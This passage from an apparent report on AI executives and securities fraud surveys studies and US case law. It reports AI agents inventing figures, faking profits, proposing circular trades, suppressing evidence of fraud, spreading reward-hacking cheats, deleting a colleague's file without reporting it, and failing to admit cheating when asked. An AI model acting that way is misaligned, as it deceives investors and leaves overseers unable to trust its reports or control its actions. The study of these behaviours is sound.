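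An AI that prefers true numbers also gives investors only partial protection. In this dilemma, it has to accept that they will undervalue the company for a time, which is probably worthwhile if it means nobody has to correct the accounts. Its preference would not prevent act (c), because all 1,000 scripts are accurate.

### False claims in a simulated market

Li, Acquisti and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*, studied what AI agents wrote when nobody had designed a situation to tempt them. They analysed 2,583 emails between agents running competing vending machine businesses. The agents used 13 models across 20 simulations, each covering a year. The agents were told to run a profitable business, with no mention of honesty. An AI judge classified the emails, and a program checked their factual claims against the simulation's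 records.

About 12.6% of the emails contained a false claim, manipulation, a threat or an attempt to fix prices. False claims made up roughly two-thirds of these. The study found no sign that agents sent more such emails when their revenue was falling, as they should have if poor results push AI models to misrepresent things. The odds of such an email were 0.85 times as high when revenue was falling (95% confidence interval 0.28 to 2.45). The test could use only 196 emails, so falling revenue could have cut the odds by more than two-thirds or more than doubled them.

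Running low on stock raised the odds that an agent would send an improper email by 58%, which would take an agent from 12% of its emails to about 18%. The effect was smaller when other AI models judged the emails. The odds were also 65% higher when the other business had recently sent the agent an improper email.

The agents' incentives could explain why stock mattered and revenue apparently did not. An agent that needed stock could gain by misleading a competitor who had some. An agent with falling revenue had no board to deceive, and its emails could not change its profit, which the simulation calculated. In Lu's experiment, by contrast, the board judged the model by the model's own report.

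Many of the false claims may have been careless. The agents made 137 false statements about payments, all of which they could have checked in their bank records. In 73% of these cases, the agent had looked at the records within the previous simulated day. The main AI judge examined the reasoning behind 131 false claims and found no confirmed plans to deceive, though two other AI judges found a few. Li and colleagues could see only summaries of the models' reasoning, so they may have missed some plans.

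Eugene Soltes of Harvard Business School, who studied agents in the same kind of simulation, was more certain about intent. He told the Harvard Gazette (2026) that the misconduct he saw, such as withholding refunds and colluding on prices, "was not an accident". Both views can be right, because Li and colleagues found confirmed intent mostly in the emails about price-fixing. An investor who relies on a false figure loses the same amount whether the AI executive invented it or failed to check it, but the difference could decide a fraud case.

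### Goals that leave something out

Lu's experiment combined a threat, a goal and an opportunity. *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (Ling, Han and Wang, 2026) separated some of these influences by giving eight models the same economic decisions under different kinds of pressure. In some versions, the model had only a performance goal. In others, the user asked it to break a rule, or someone else, such as a manager or client, pressed it to do so.

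In one group of cases, a model managed a portfolio with a limit on how much of a risky asset it could hold. When a user asked outright for a trade that broke the limit, none of the eight models made it. When the models had a target for returns but no such request, two broke the limit 92% and 94% of the time, and another two did so more than 30% of the time.

That pattern did not hold across the full set of 828 cases. Most models broke rules more often when a user asked them to. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, broke rules in 31% of its actions after a request and 14% when given only a goal, while GPT-5.4 did so in about 11% in both conditions. Still, a model that refuses a request to break a rule may break the same rule to reach a target. Alder's AI executive might refuse a request to cut the warranty reserve to reach 50 cents a share, but cut it anyway if the board told it only to reach 50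 cents.

Ling and colleagues also ran some agents for 30 periods with a memory of earlier periods. Some that had followed the rules at first began to break them as their targets rose. A test that lasts one quarter could miss this.

*CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers from the AI company Sakana AI and the audit firm KPMG AZSA, tested much newer models in a simulated coffee market. A separate AI agent ran each of two farmers, two roasters and two retailers for 90 days. In one experiment, where both roasters had a revenue target, GPT-6 Astra was running one of them and proposed that the two sell each other goods at inflated prices, a recognised form of accounting fraud. If Alder sold a competitor $5 million of drills and bought $5 million of overpriced saws in return, both companies could report $5 million more revenue without finding a new customer.

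Circular trades need a partner, and although Claude Sonnet 5.5 refused every proposal, other models often accepted. Nobody had threatened the agents with dismissal, so this kind of misconduct doesn't require a threat. The target seems to have mattered more. Circular trades helped a company reach a revenue target but did little for its net income, because the simulation's closing rules removed most of the profit from them.

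Claude Sonnet 5.5 refused to cheat, but it did not appear to be a weak manager. In the main test, which rewarded net income and had no revenue target, it earned an average of $15,925, compared with $14,369 for GPT-6 Astra. Each average comes from only three runs, and Claude's results varied by more than the difference between the two averages.

### The role and the company it keeps

A model may also respond differently to the same pressure depending on who applies it. *Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?* (Wang, 2026) reports a test in which AI agents, acting as senior associates on an audit, estimated a figure that someone then challenged without offering new evidence. The agents gave way to the partner in charge of the audit, to colleagues and to a reviewer from another firm, but in most of the twelve model settings they did not give way to the client's chief financial officer.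 They changed their estimates less when the challenge came with a career inducement, which they described as a threat to their independence.

Pressure from a client's finance chief is a standard example in auditing ethics, and the models' training data presumably includes many versions of it. That could also help explain why the models resisted such pressure in Bertomeu and colleagues' dilemma. Lu's financial manager, by contrast, had no professional code, and the threat came from the board it was supposed to serve. Alder's AI executive might find an AI auditor much harder to influence than a human audit partner who wanted to keep Alder as a client.

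Loyalty to the company can also cause trouble. In *I must delete the evidence*, Rivasseau (2026) put 16 models in a scenario where they could protect a company's profit by suppressing evidence of fraud and harm to people, and most of them did so. A single scenario is weak evidence of how often this would happen, but it suggests that the role given to an AI executive is part of the risk, because an instruction to "protect the company" could lead it to conceal wrongdoing.

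An AI executive may also consist of many agents that share their work, like the network Skyfall uses. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments, with more than 20,000 agents, on whether cheating spreads in such groups. The agents could pass their tasks by fooling an automated check. When the shared record of earlier work was empty, 33% of agents cheated, compared with 94% after they saw a teammate's cheat succeed. Most agents copied the cheat even when it was marked as rejected.

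The habit carried over to new work. On a different problem with an empty record, 70% of the agents that had earlier seen a cheat succeed cheated again, compared with 32% of the others. None of the tasks involved company accounts. Still, if one of Alder's agents changed an estimate to close a gap in earnings, others could learn the method from the shared files even after a reviewer had reversed the entry. Auditors would need to see that entry, so Alder should keep it in a log that the other agents cannot read.

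### People who let a machine cheat for them

A board could get fraud from an AI executive without wanting it, but some people may delegate because they want a result without having to ask for the fraud that produces it. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) describes 13 experiments on this kind of delegation. In the basic task, participants reported die rolls and earned more for higher numbers. About 95% were honest when they reported the rolls themselves.

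Other participants had a program do the reporting. Some had to write rules for which number it should report for each roll, and about 75% of them remained honest. Others only set the program's goal, on a dial that ran from accuracy to profit, and 12% to 16% of them remained honest. Turning the dial toward profit leads to reports similar to those produced by dishonest rules, but participants don't have to write an explicit instruction to lie, such as "report a six when the die shows a two."

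This is consistent with Ling and colleagues' portfolio test. The people in the die experiments were most willing to cheat when they could set a goal, and the models in the portfolio test broke the limit only when they were given a goal and nothing else. A board that tells its AI executive to meet the consensus forecast every quarter could therefore end up with false accounts, even though the board never asked for them and the AI would have refused such a request.

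Köbis and colleagues also had people write instructions in ordinary language, either to language models or to other people. Participants did not consistently ask machines to cheat more often than they asked humans, but the machines were far more likely than the humans to carry out fully dishonest instructions. Safeguards made the machines comply less often, but usually did not stop them entirely. An explicit ban on cheating in the specific task worked best. Alder's owners would therefore do better to forbid their AI executive from changing an estimate to reach a target than to ask it to act with integrity.

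An earlier accounting experiment suggests the opposite. In *The Attenuating Effect of Intelligent Agents and Agent Autonomy*, Kipp, Curtis and Li (2020) asked experienced managers to make financial reporting decisions with the help of either a human assistant or a software agent. The managers who worked with software reported less aggressively. They felt more in control of the software and found it harder to shift responsibility onto it than onto a human assistant.

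Kipp's managers received help from the software but still decided what to report, whereas in the die experiments the program did the reporting and participants could leave the dishonest step to it. Kipp and colleagues also found that managers reported more aggressively when their assistant, human or software, had more autonomy. An AI executive would have far more autonomy than an accounting tool from 2020, so the reassuring result probably applies best to a finance chief who uses AI for calculations and personally signs off each important estimate.

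The incentives were different too. A participant in an online die game risks very little by cheating, while an experienced manager knows that false accounts can end a career. But the managers were making decisions about an imaginary company, so they lost nothing by being careful.

### How much current models cheat

Most of the models in these experiments are old by the standards of December 2026. All four that faked profits in Lu's experiment came out in 2025. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* provides more current data on how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, for example by tampering with the scoring or crossing a boundary. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each model faces 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five runs of each variant. In one run, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team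 was still using, and finished without reporting it.

The table combines figures from the tracker with others reported in InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026):

| | Share of runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
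| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The choice of model could matter a great deal, and the developer's name is only a rough guide to how often a model cheats. OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven models that cheated least, but the cheating rates of Google's models ranged from 8.0% to 62.8%. Li and colleagues also found much larger differences between models from the same developer than between the developers' averages.

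None of the scenarios in Gray Swan's test involves a model preparing a company's accounts. The headline of Cawley (2026), *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, quotes the argument for taking the results seriously anyway. Anthropic research mentioned by InternetUA provides some support for this argument, since models that learned to cheat during training later misbehaved more seriously.

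But a model that scores well on ordinary tasks may still keep dishonest accounts. GPT-6 Astra proposed circular trades in the coffee market, but its close successor has the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's test. The later version may have improved, or the two tests may measure different things. The GLM models from the Chinese developer Z.ai also rank differently from test to test. GLM-5 broke the fewest rules of the eight models that Ling and colleagues tested, while Z.ai's models were among the worst in Gray Swan's test.

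Even a low rate of cheating could matter to a company that makes many estimates. Suppose Alder's AI executive reviews forty of them each quarter and treats each as a separate opportunity to cheat. The chance that it cheats on at least one is 27% at a rate of 0.8%, and 81% at a rate of 4.1%. The real chance could be much lower, because the AI has no reason to cheat on most estimates, or higher in a quarter when Alder is a fraction of a cent short.

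Asking an AI executive afterwards would not be enough to establish whether it had done anything wrong. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested models on cybersecurity tasks and then asked them whether they had done anything forbidden or suspicious. The models did not reliably admit to attempted cheating, and described it as wrong less than half the time. According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, the rates of attempted cheating over 475 runs included 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7.

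Some of the models may have misunderstood the rules, since they often described a forbidden action as permitted. An AI executive could similarly mistake a convenient warranty estimate for a reasonable one and sincerely tell the auditor that it is reasonable. This is another reason for the auditor to check the logs of how the AI reached the estimate.

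## Optimism and forecasts that United States law permits

An AI executive that reports a loss as a profit in the accounts has made a false statement. Acts (b) and (c) at Alder Tools are harder to classify, because any forecast can turn out wrong and every sentence in the chosen call script is true. Rule 10b-5, the main United States rule against securities fraud, forbids a company from making an untrue statement of a material fact or omitting a material fact needed to keep its other statements from being misleading. Investors who sue must prove scienter, meaning intent to deceive or, in most courts, recklessness. They must also show that the statement could have misled a reasonable investor, and many suits over corporate optimism fail on that point alone.

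### Facts that matter and praise that doesn't

A fact is material if a reasonable investor would want to know it when deciding. In TSC Industries v. Northway (1976), the Supreme Court required a substantial likelihood that the missing fact would have significantly changed the "total mix" of information. Basic v. Levinson (1988) applied that test to Rule 10b-5 and added that the materiality of events that may never happen depends on both their probability and their size. So a 10% chance of losing the chain that buys half of Alder's drills could be material, even though the certain loss of a corner shop would not be.

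No fixed percentage determines whether an error in a company's accounts is material. The SEC's staff advised in 1999 that even a small error may be material if it hides a failure to meet analysts' consensus forecast. Alder's cut to the warranty reserve hid such a failure, so the cut's small size would be a poor defence if the new estimate was wrong.

Puffery is praise, such as "we had a terrific quarter", that is too vague for a court to treat as a factual claim. Courts dismiss suits over it because they assume that no reasonable investor relies on such phrases. Huang and colleagues' findings on abnormal tone cast some doubt on this, because investors did respond to unjustified optimism at first. An AI executive that searched for wording both effective and legally safe might therefore use a lot of puffery. But a court has to judge the particular statement, and a small average response across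 thousands of releases doesn't show that one adjective would have changed a reasonable investor's decision.

### Opinions that somebody has to hold

The pharmacy company Omnicare told investors that it believed its contracts complied with the law. The government later sued, alleging that drug makers had paid it kickbacks. In Omnicare (2015), the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion is not an untrue statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong.

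An opinion can still break the law if the speaker doesn't hold it, or if it contains a false fact. "We expect to keep our lead because our patent runs until 2032" is false if the patent expires in 2028. An opinion can also mislead by leaving out how the speaker formed it. In Omnicare, the Supreme Court gave the example of a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful but has not consulted a lawyer. The case concerned the documents that companies file when they sell shares, but several appeals courts have since applied its reasoning to Rule 10b-5.

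The Court also noted that investors don't expect that every fact a company knows will support its opinion. Alder could honestly forecast 51 cents a share even if one regional manager expected 55. But in act (b), 55 cents is the AI executive's best estimate, and nobody at Alder seems to expect 51.

When an AI system writes "we believe," a listener would assume that somebody at Alder had weighed the evidence and reached a view. If the system added the phrase to lower legal risk, perhaps nobody had, and an investor could make the untested argument that Alder left out a fact about how it formed the opinion. Alder could reply that its system had studied the order book more thoroughly than any finance chief would have. That would be a good answer if Alder could show from its logs that the system did the analysis before choosing the wording.

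### Half-truths and silence

Macquarie Infrastructure owned terminals that stored heavy fuel oil. A United Nations agency had adopted a rule that would sharply reduce demand for that fuel, but the company did not discuss the risk with investors. Its shares fell about 41% when it reported losing storage business. Investors argued that SEC rules had required it to disclose the trend.

In Macquarie (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously held that pure silence cannot support a private suit under the part of Rule 10b-5 that covers misleading statements, even if the company had a duty to speak, but a half-truth can. In the Court's example, a child who eats a whole cake and doesn't tell his parents is silent, while one who tells them he had dessert is telling a half-truth. The SEC can still act against a company that leaves out information the agency's rules require.

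Suppose again that Alder's drill orders rose 6% while its saw orders fell 4%:

| What Alder tells investors | Likely treatment in a private suit |
|---|---|
| Nothing about orders | Pure silence, so no claim |
| "Drill orders rose 6%" | Probably lawful, because it implies nothing about saws |
| "Demand for our tools is strong, with drill orders up 6%" | Possible half-truth, because saws are tools too |
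| The same, followed by "saw orders fell 4%" | Probably lawful |

An AI executive that scored its drafts for legal risk would often say nothing rather than give a partial explanation. Silence may make investors suspect the worst, but it doesn't expose the company to a lawsuit.

### The safe harbor for forecasts

Congress added a safe harbor in 1995 to encourage companies to publish forecasts without fearing a lawsuit over every miss. As the U.S. Code sets it out, the protection covers projections of revenue, earnings per share and similar items, management's plans, and the assumptions behind them. A company that files regular reports with the SEC can avoid liability in a private suit by either of two main routes:

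- **Warning.** The company identifies the statement as a forecast and adds "meaningful cautionary statements" about important factors that could make the result differ.
- **Knowledge.** The investor fails to prove that the speaker actually knew the forecast was false or misleading.

The law also protects immaterial forecasts. On an earnings call, the company can meet the warning requirement by saying that a statement is a forecast and that results may differ materially, and by naming an available document that lists the reasons. Many calls open with a legal paragraph for this purpose.

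Courts generally expect warnings to be more than boilerplate. An investor learns almost nothing from "Economic conditions may affect our results" but can use "a 10% rise in steel prices would cost us two cents a share." In the 2015 Harman case, the federal appeals court in Washington held that a warning is not meaningful if historical facts make it misleading, as when a company describes a problem it already has as only a possibility. An AI executive could easily write precise warnings, but it could also write so many that investors miss the important one.

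Many courts read the "or" between the two routes literally, so in those courts a good enough warning protects even a forecast that the speaker knew was false. Critics object that this lets a company lie as long as it lists enough risks. For act (b), the most useful thing Alder could tell investors is that its own forecast is 55 cents, and a court that followed Harman might find any warning misleading if it left that out.

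The safe harbor has large gaps. It excludes forecasts in financial statements that follow generally accepted accounting principles. Alder's warranty reserve is a forecast of future repairs, but it appears in those statements, so act (a) gets no protection. The safe harbor also excludes statements made in connection with an initial public offering, when a company first sells shares to the public and investors have the least history to check its claims against. A parallel provision covers suits under the Securities Act, the law on share offerings. Both provisions apply only to private suits, so neither stops the SEC or prosecutors.

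The safe harbor also does not create a duty to update a forecast. If Alder honestly expected 51 cents when it gave guidance, and a week later its system raised the estimate to 55 cents, this statute would not require Alder to tell anyone.

### When no officer formed the forecast

To use the knowledge route against a company, an investor must prove that an executive officer made or approved the forecast and actually knew it was false or misleading. SEC rules define executive officers as the president, vice presidents who run major parts of the business, and other persons who make policy. In the Exchange Act, the law that contains Alder's safe harbor, a "person" is a human being, a company or a government body. An AI system is none of these, so it does not fit the definition of an executive officer, whatever title its owners give it.

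Suppose Alder's AI executive publishes the range of 50 to 52 cents by itself. Read literally, the statute then protects Alder even without a warning, since no executive officer made or approved the forecast and the investor cannot prove that one did. The result depends oddly on how closely humans were involved:

| How Alder issued the guidance | Protection through the knowledge route |
|---|---|
| The finance chief saw the 55-cent forecast and approved 50 to 52 | No, if the investor can prove it |
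| The finance chief approved 50 to 52 without seeing the other figure | Probably |
| The AI executive published it and no officer approved it | Yes, on a literal reading |

A court might well resist the literal reading, because Congress in 1995 had no reason to imagine a company forecast that no officer had made or approved. A judge could decide that an officer who authorised the system to issue guidance had approved everything it issued. But the investor would still have to prove that the officer actually knew the forecast was false, not just that the officer was careless or even ordinarily reckless. An officer who never saw the 55-cent figure did not have that knowledge.

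This gives companies an incentive not to have officers check the AI's forecasts. The defence suggested earlier for act (b), in which the AI executive records its own forecast before drafting guidance, works best if an officer compares that forecast with the guidance. A cautious lawyer might advise the officer not to compare them. Congress could remove that incentive by denying the knowledge route to any forecast that no officer had reviewed.

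A private suit over act (b) is also unlikely because the investors it harms would have little reason to start a class action. Low guidance harms people who sell before the results, rather than people who buy. Sellers can sue, as they did in Basic, where investors had sold their shares after their company denied that it was in merger talks. But Alder's low guidance would cost sellers only about 2.9 cents a share, based on estimates by Bartov and colleagues. If investors sold 10 million Alder shares before the results, they would lose about $290,000 in total. The SEC would be more likely to challenge the guidance.

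Neither the SEC nor Congress appears to have changed the safe harbor for forecasts in 2026, but SEC chair Paul Atkins has suggested a new one for omissions. It would protect companies that don't disclose how a widely publicised event affects them, if the event is reasonably likely to affect most companies, according to The D&O Diary's *SEC Chair Atkins Proposed Further Securities Litigation and Disclosure Reform* (2026). *SEC Chair Paul Atkins Pushes Risk Factor Reform*, a commentary by the law firm Foley & Lardner, described the idea as still conceptual, with no formal rulemaking.

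The US Chamber of Commerce supports such a rule, according to Bloomberg Government's *SEC Move to Trim Corporate Risks Galvanizes Safe Harbor Debate*. Norges Bank Investment Management, which invests Norway's oil fund, objected that when a risk is common, investors most need to know how each company is exposed to it. This objection applies directly to an AI executive. Everyone may know about a new tariff on steel, but only Alder knows how much steel it has already bought at the old price.

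In May, Atkins also invited comments on modernising public offerings, including the rules on what companies may say around an offering. The SEC had not updated those rules in more than 20 years. Free Writings' *Chair Atkins Previews Additional Potential IPO and Communications Rules Changes* (2026) reports a July deadline for comments but no proposal to change the forecast safe harbor.

### What companies claim about their own AI

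Courts have recently applied these tests to companies that promote their AI. The case against Albert Saniger, who founded the shopping startup Nate in 2018, involves claims much closer to fact than to puffery. Nate promised that its app would let people buy from any online shop with a single tap. A shopper would press "buy" on a pair of sneakers, and the AI would choose the size, enter the address and pay. The account below consists of allegations, and Saniger has pleaded not guilty.

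The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York says in *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme* that Saniger told investors Nate could complete purchases "without human intervention", apart from unusual "edge cases". The SEC's complaint (2025) alleges that he told one investor the automation rate was above 90%. He also assured an investor that Nate was not a bot or a combination of bots, according to *The First Real Test*, a note by the law firm Quinn Emanuel.

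Nate had bought some AI technology and hired data scientists to develop it, but prosecutors say that the true automation rate was effectively zero. Hundreds of contractors in a Philippine call centre typed in the orders by hand. After a tropical storm disrupted their work in October 2021, Nate opened another centre in Romania, and Saniger had staff process investors' orders first so that investors would not notice the delays, CBS News reports from the indictment. That autumn he also told engineers to build the kind of bots he had said Nate did not use. According to a summary by the law firm Holland & Knight (2025), the SEC alleges that he had engineers stand by during product demonstrations to complete the test purchases.

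Prosecutors say Albert Saniger restricted access to the dashboard that showed Nate's automation rate and called the figures a trade secret. After a news article questioned Nate's AI in June 2022, he allegedly repeated that people handled only edge cases and a few supporting tasks. Nate collapsed in 2023, and its investors lost nearly all the money they had put in. The SEC's *Alberto Saniger Mantinan, a/k/a Albert Saniger* (2025) puts the amount raised at more than $42 million.

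In April 2025, prosecutors charged Saniger with one count of securities fraud and one of wire fraud, each with a maximum sentence of 20 years. The SEC filed a civil suit that seeks penalties, repayment of gains and an order barring him from serving as an officer or director. According to Quinn Emanuel, he waived extradition and was released on a $250,000 bond. The criminal court set a September 2026 deadline for pretrial motions and a status conference for November 5. The firm called it the first case about AI disclosures to head toward trial instead of settling.

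The doctrines above offer Saniger little help if prosecutors prove the facts. An automation rate is a present fact that somebody can check, so it is neither puffery nor a forecast. Nate was also a private company, and the safe harbor covers only companies that file regular reports. A listed company could make a similar misstatement about an AI executive, for example by telling investors that the system sets guidance alone when a finance team rewrites it every quarter.

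Investors sued GitLab, which sells tools for software developers, saying it had exaggerated what its AI could do. In August 2025 a federal court in California dismissed their complaint, partly because it found the statements to be puffery or forecasts. Pao, Waxman and Piroli (2026), in *2025's Defining AI Securities Litigation*, attribute the result partly to GitLab's frequent use of "we believe", "we think" and "we feel". The investors' evidence was also weak. Three former employees described gaps in performance, but none identified a feature that fell short or explained how.

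The boundary can look arbitrary. In a suit over General Motors' self-driving unit Cruise, the court dismissed claims about the phrase "fully driverless" but let claims about "Level 4 autonomy" proceed, although the two phrases mean nearly the same thing. Pao and colleagues explain that Level 4 has a technical definition, and the court could not judge that early in the case whether the cars met it. They expect some companies to become vaguer in response. An AI executive that learned from such rulings could make that change faster than a legal department, and investors would get less precise information.

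The number of AI-related securities class actions is growing from a low base. *Trends in AI-Related Securities Class Actions Through 2025*, by Shah, Riper and Nasta, counts 51 from 2020 through 2025, including a record 16 in 2025, about 8% of all securities class actions that year. In 33 of the 51, investors alleged that the company had overstated its AI. Courts granted motions to dismiss in all nine major rulings between 2023 and mid-2025, though some only in part. Eight suits had settled, for a median of about $4 million, compared with nearly $13 million for securities class actions generally.

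Weiner (2026), in *Inflated AI claims are under fire—and the regulatory reckoning is coming*, also observes that many disputes now concern whether a company's AI meaningfully changes the economics of the business, rather than whether the AI exists. Such an effect is harder to prove or disprove than Nate's automation rate, because a company can have real AI and rising profits without the AI having caused the rise.

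### A true script chosen for its slant

Act (c) falls between the GitLab and Nate cases. Alder's script contains checkable figures, as Nate's pitch did, but they are all correct.

Alder's lawyers would argue that investors expect executives to put good news first, and that investors discount what they hear accordingly. In Shields v. Citytrust (1994), the federal appeals court in New York said that managers need not take a gloomy view of the future and can be expected to sound confident, as far as current data allow. The lawyers would add that the earnings release contains every figure and that human teams throw away drafts too. If emphasis alone were unlawful, investors could sue over almost any call before a bad quarter, and companies would respond by saying less.

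Investors would cite an earlier decision of the same court, McMahan v. Wherehouse (1990), which held that statements that are each literally true can still mislead a reasonable investor who considers them together and in context. In Virginia Bankshares (1991), a case about a merger vote, the Supreme Court said that true facts elsewhere can neutralise a misleading statement, but not if only a financial analyst would spot the conflict. Many listeners on an earnings call are financial analysts, which helps Alder, but most people who read the transcript at home are not.

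The argument that investors discount executives' optimism is weaker when the executive is an AI, because investors have no experience judging how much to discount a statement chosen as the best of 1,000 drafts.

Still, investors would have to name something specific that misled them, which GitLab's investors could not do. A complaint that saws came last, or that the other 999 drafts were less cheerful, would probably fail. A complaint about the comparisons would be stronger. Suppose saw orders are down 4% from last year but up 3% from the year before that. If the script reads "drill orders rose 6% and saw orders rose 3%" without giving the periods, both percentages are correct, but listeners will think saw orders are up from last year.

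So a search that changes only order, emphasis and adjectives is probably lawful, but one that drops a fact needed to understand another may produce a half-truth. Alder's filter wouldn't catch the half-truth, because it discards only statements that the records don't support, and the records support both percentages. A better filter would have a separate model read each script and answer simple questions, such as whether saw orders rose or fell over the past year. Alder could then reject any script that led the model to a wrong answer.

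The search could also make it hard for Alder to argue in its defence that its adjectives were too vague to matter, if its own system had predicted that they would raise analysts' forecasts for the year by 14 cents a share.

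## Rule 10b-5 when a machine chooses the words

The search in act (c) could produce the sentence "drill orders rose 6% and saw orders rose 3%", which hides the latest 4% fall in saw orders by mixing comparison years. Even if a court agrees that this is a material half-truth, investors still have to show that Alder or somebody who works for it made or spread the statement with scienter. That could be difficult if an AI executive wrote the sentence and nobody at Alder noticed the problem.

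### What investors and the SEC have to prove

The courts have built up a longer list of requirements for private investors than for the SEC:

| | Private investor | SEC | For Alder's sentence about saws |
|---|---|---|---|
| A false or misleading statement, or a fraudulent scheme | Yes | Yes | Easy, once somebody checks the comparison years |
| Materiality | Yes | Yes | Easier than usual if Alder's system predicted a large effect on forecasts |
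| Scienter | Yes | Yes | Hard if no employee knew |
| A connection with buying or selling shares | Yes | Yes | Easy |
| Reliance on the deception | Yes | No | Easy for a public call, harder for private chats |
| A loss that the deception caused | Yes | No | Hard if the effect on the price is small |

The connection with trading is easy to show because it is enough that the company misled people who traded, even if Alder did not trade.

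Reliance on a public call is easy to prove because Basic, the 1988 case on merger denials, lets courts presume that investors who buy at the market price rely on the public information that price reflects. That presumption doesn't cover act (d), where the AI executive tells each investor something different in private. An investor could use the chat transcript to prove reliance, but thousands of investors with different transcripts would struggle to sue as a group.

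To prove a loss, investors have to separate the effect of the deception from everything else that moved the price. If Alder's $40 shares fell by $2 on results day and the half-truth accounted for five cents of that, few lawyers would take the case.

### Who makes the statement

Part of Rule 10b-5 applies only to those who "make" an untrue or misleading statement. In Janus (2011), an investment adviser had helped prepare a mutual fund's prospectuses, which allegedly misdescribed the fund's policies on rapid trading. The fund, a separate legal entity, had issued them in its own name. The Supreme Court ruled five to four that the adviser had not made the statements, according to SCOTUSblog's *Janus Capital Group, Inc. v. First Derivative Traders*. The maker is whoever has "ultimate authority" over what a statement says and whether and how to communicate it, as quoted in Cooley's *Supreme Court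 limits 10b-5 liability to companies and company officials making statements*. If a statement names its speaker, that is strong evidence of who made it.

The Court compared the adviser to a speechwriter, whose words belong to the person who delivers the speech. The comparison fits an AI executive that drafts a script for a human. If Alder's finance chief approves the script without reading it and then delivers it, both the finance chief and Alder have made the statement. The failure to read it is relevant to scienter, but it doesn't make someone else the speaker.

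Even if no human approved the script, Alder is still the maker of the statement, because it issued the statement in its name and could have stopped it. The law firm Venable's *Rogue AI Agents Won't Be Testifying—You Will* (2026) explains that a system's conduct counts as the company's own when it falls within the authority the company gave it or appeared to give it. A company can also be bound by an unauthorised act that it later accepts or leaves unchallenged. So Alder could not escape responsibility for the statement by arguing that its AI executive had exceeded its instructions, especially if the script stayed on its website for a month.

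It is less clear whether an individual officer would also be a maker. An officer who switched the system on and could stop it arguably had authority over whether to communicate the script, but Janus doesn't settle whether an unused power is enough. If the system spoke in a clone of the finance chief's voice, listeners would attribute the words to the finance chief. That would be evidence that the finance chief was the maker, which the finance chief could try to rebut by showing that Alder had never asked for approval.

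A supplier that built and ran Alder's AI executive would be in much the same position as the adviser in *Janus*. The law review article *Lies Without Liars?* explains that, under the ruling, the adviser had not made a misrepresentation even if it had caused a lie to appear in the prospectus. The supplier might have designed the search, chosen the scoring model and hosted every draft, but Alder would be the maker of the statement as long as it had the final say.

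In Lorenzo (2019, available on FindLaw), the Supreme Court held that anyone who spreads a false statement with intent to defraud can violate the parts of Rule 10b-5 that forbid fraudulent schemes and practices, even if someone else was its maker. Francis Lorenzo, who worked at a brokerage firm, emailed investors that a company had $10 million in "confirmed assets", though he knew it had just reported total assets of less than $400,000. He was not the maker of the statements because his boss had supplied the content and approved the emails. The Court added that liability would typically be inappropriate for someone only tangentially involved, such as a mailroom clerk.

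At Alder, an investor relations manager who sends out the misleading script knowing that orders for saws fell could therefore be liable, even though the finance chief approved it. A manager who posts it without knowing about the fall in orders is closer to the mailroom clerk.

The Court was worried about frauds with a guilty helper and an innocent speaker. The SEC can pursue people who aid a violation of Rule 10b-5, but only if someone else committed the violation. If Lorenzo's boss had believed the emails and Lorenzo had not, the boss would have committed no fraud, so the SEC could not have pursued Lorenzo for aiding one. The Court's reading of the rule closed this gap for human helpers. It does not close the gap when the helper is an AI executive that has the true figures and sends the script itself, because an AI isn't a person who can violate the rule.

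### Carelessness, recklessness and intent

Leston Nay, the president of a small Chicago brokerage firm, persuaded customers to put their savings into special accounts that did not exist. He hid the fraud partly by forbidding anyone else to open his mail. The customers sued the firm's auditor, Ernst & Ernst, arguing that a proper audit would have uncovered the mail rule and then the fraud. In Hochfelder (1976), the Supreme Court held that private plaintiffs suing under Rule 10b-5 must prove scienter, which it described as intent to deceive, manipulate or defraud, and that negligence is not enough. The Court later applied the same requirement to suits brought by the SEC.

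Hochfelder left open whether recklessness could count as scienter. By 2007, every appeals court that had considered the question had held that it could, though the courts disagreed about how reckless a defendant must be. California Corporate & Securities Law's *Can AI Act With Scienter?* quotes a common definition of recklessness as "an extreme departure from the standards of ordinary care". The departure must also create a danger of misleading investors that the defendant either knew about or must have known about because it was so obvious.

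The same article asks whether using AI to draft disclosures could itself be reckless. That seems unlikely now that so many companies do it. Even skipping the human check may not be an extreme departure, since fewer than half of the organisations in the UK survey had made one mandatory. (Many of the others may check anyway.) More depends on what the officer had been told about the particular system:

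- If the AI executive had written accurate scripts for two years, a finance chief who approved the next one unread would probably be careless.
- If an auditor had warned last quarter that the system was mixing up comparison years, approving the next script unread would probably be reckless.
- If the finance chief read the sentence about saws and knew that orders had fallen, the case would look like any other fraud case.

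An officer who avoids learning the facts may still be liable. In Novak v. Kasaks (2000), the federal appeals court in New York said that investors can often show recklessness if the defendant failed to check information that the defendant had a duty to monitor. This partly offsets the safe harbor's incentive for officers not to look at an AI's forecasts. Saw orders in the past quarter are historical fact, so the safe harbor does not protect statements about them, and recklessness can be enough.

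Since 1995, investors have also had to set out facts in their complaint that create a "strong inference" of scienter before their case can reach trial. The Supreme Court explained this standard in *Tellabs, Inc. v. Makor Issues & Rights, Ltd.* (2007). Tellabs made equipment for fibre-optic networks. Its chief executive, Richard Notebaert, had allegedly told investors that demand for the company's main product was growing when he knew it was falling. The shares, which had traded as high as $67, dropped to $15.87.

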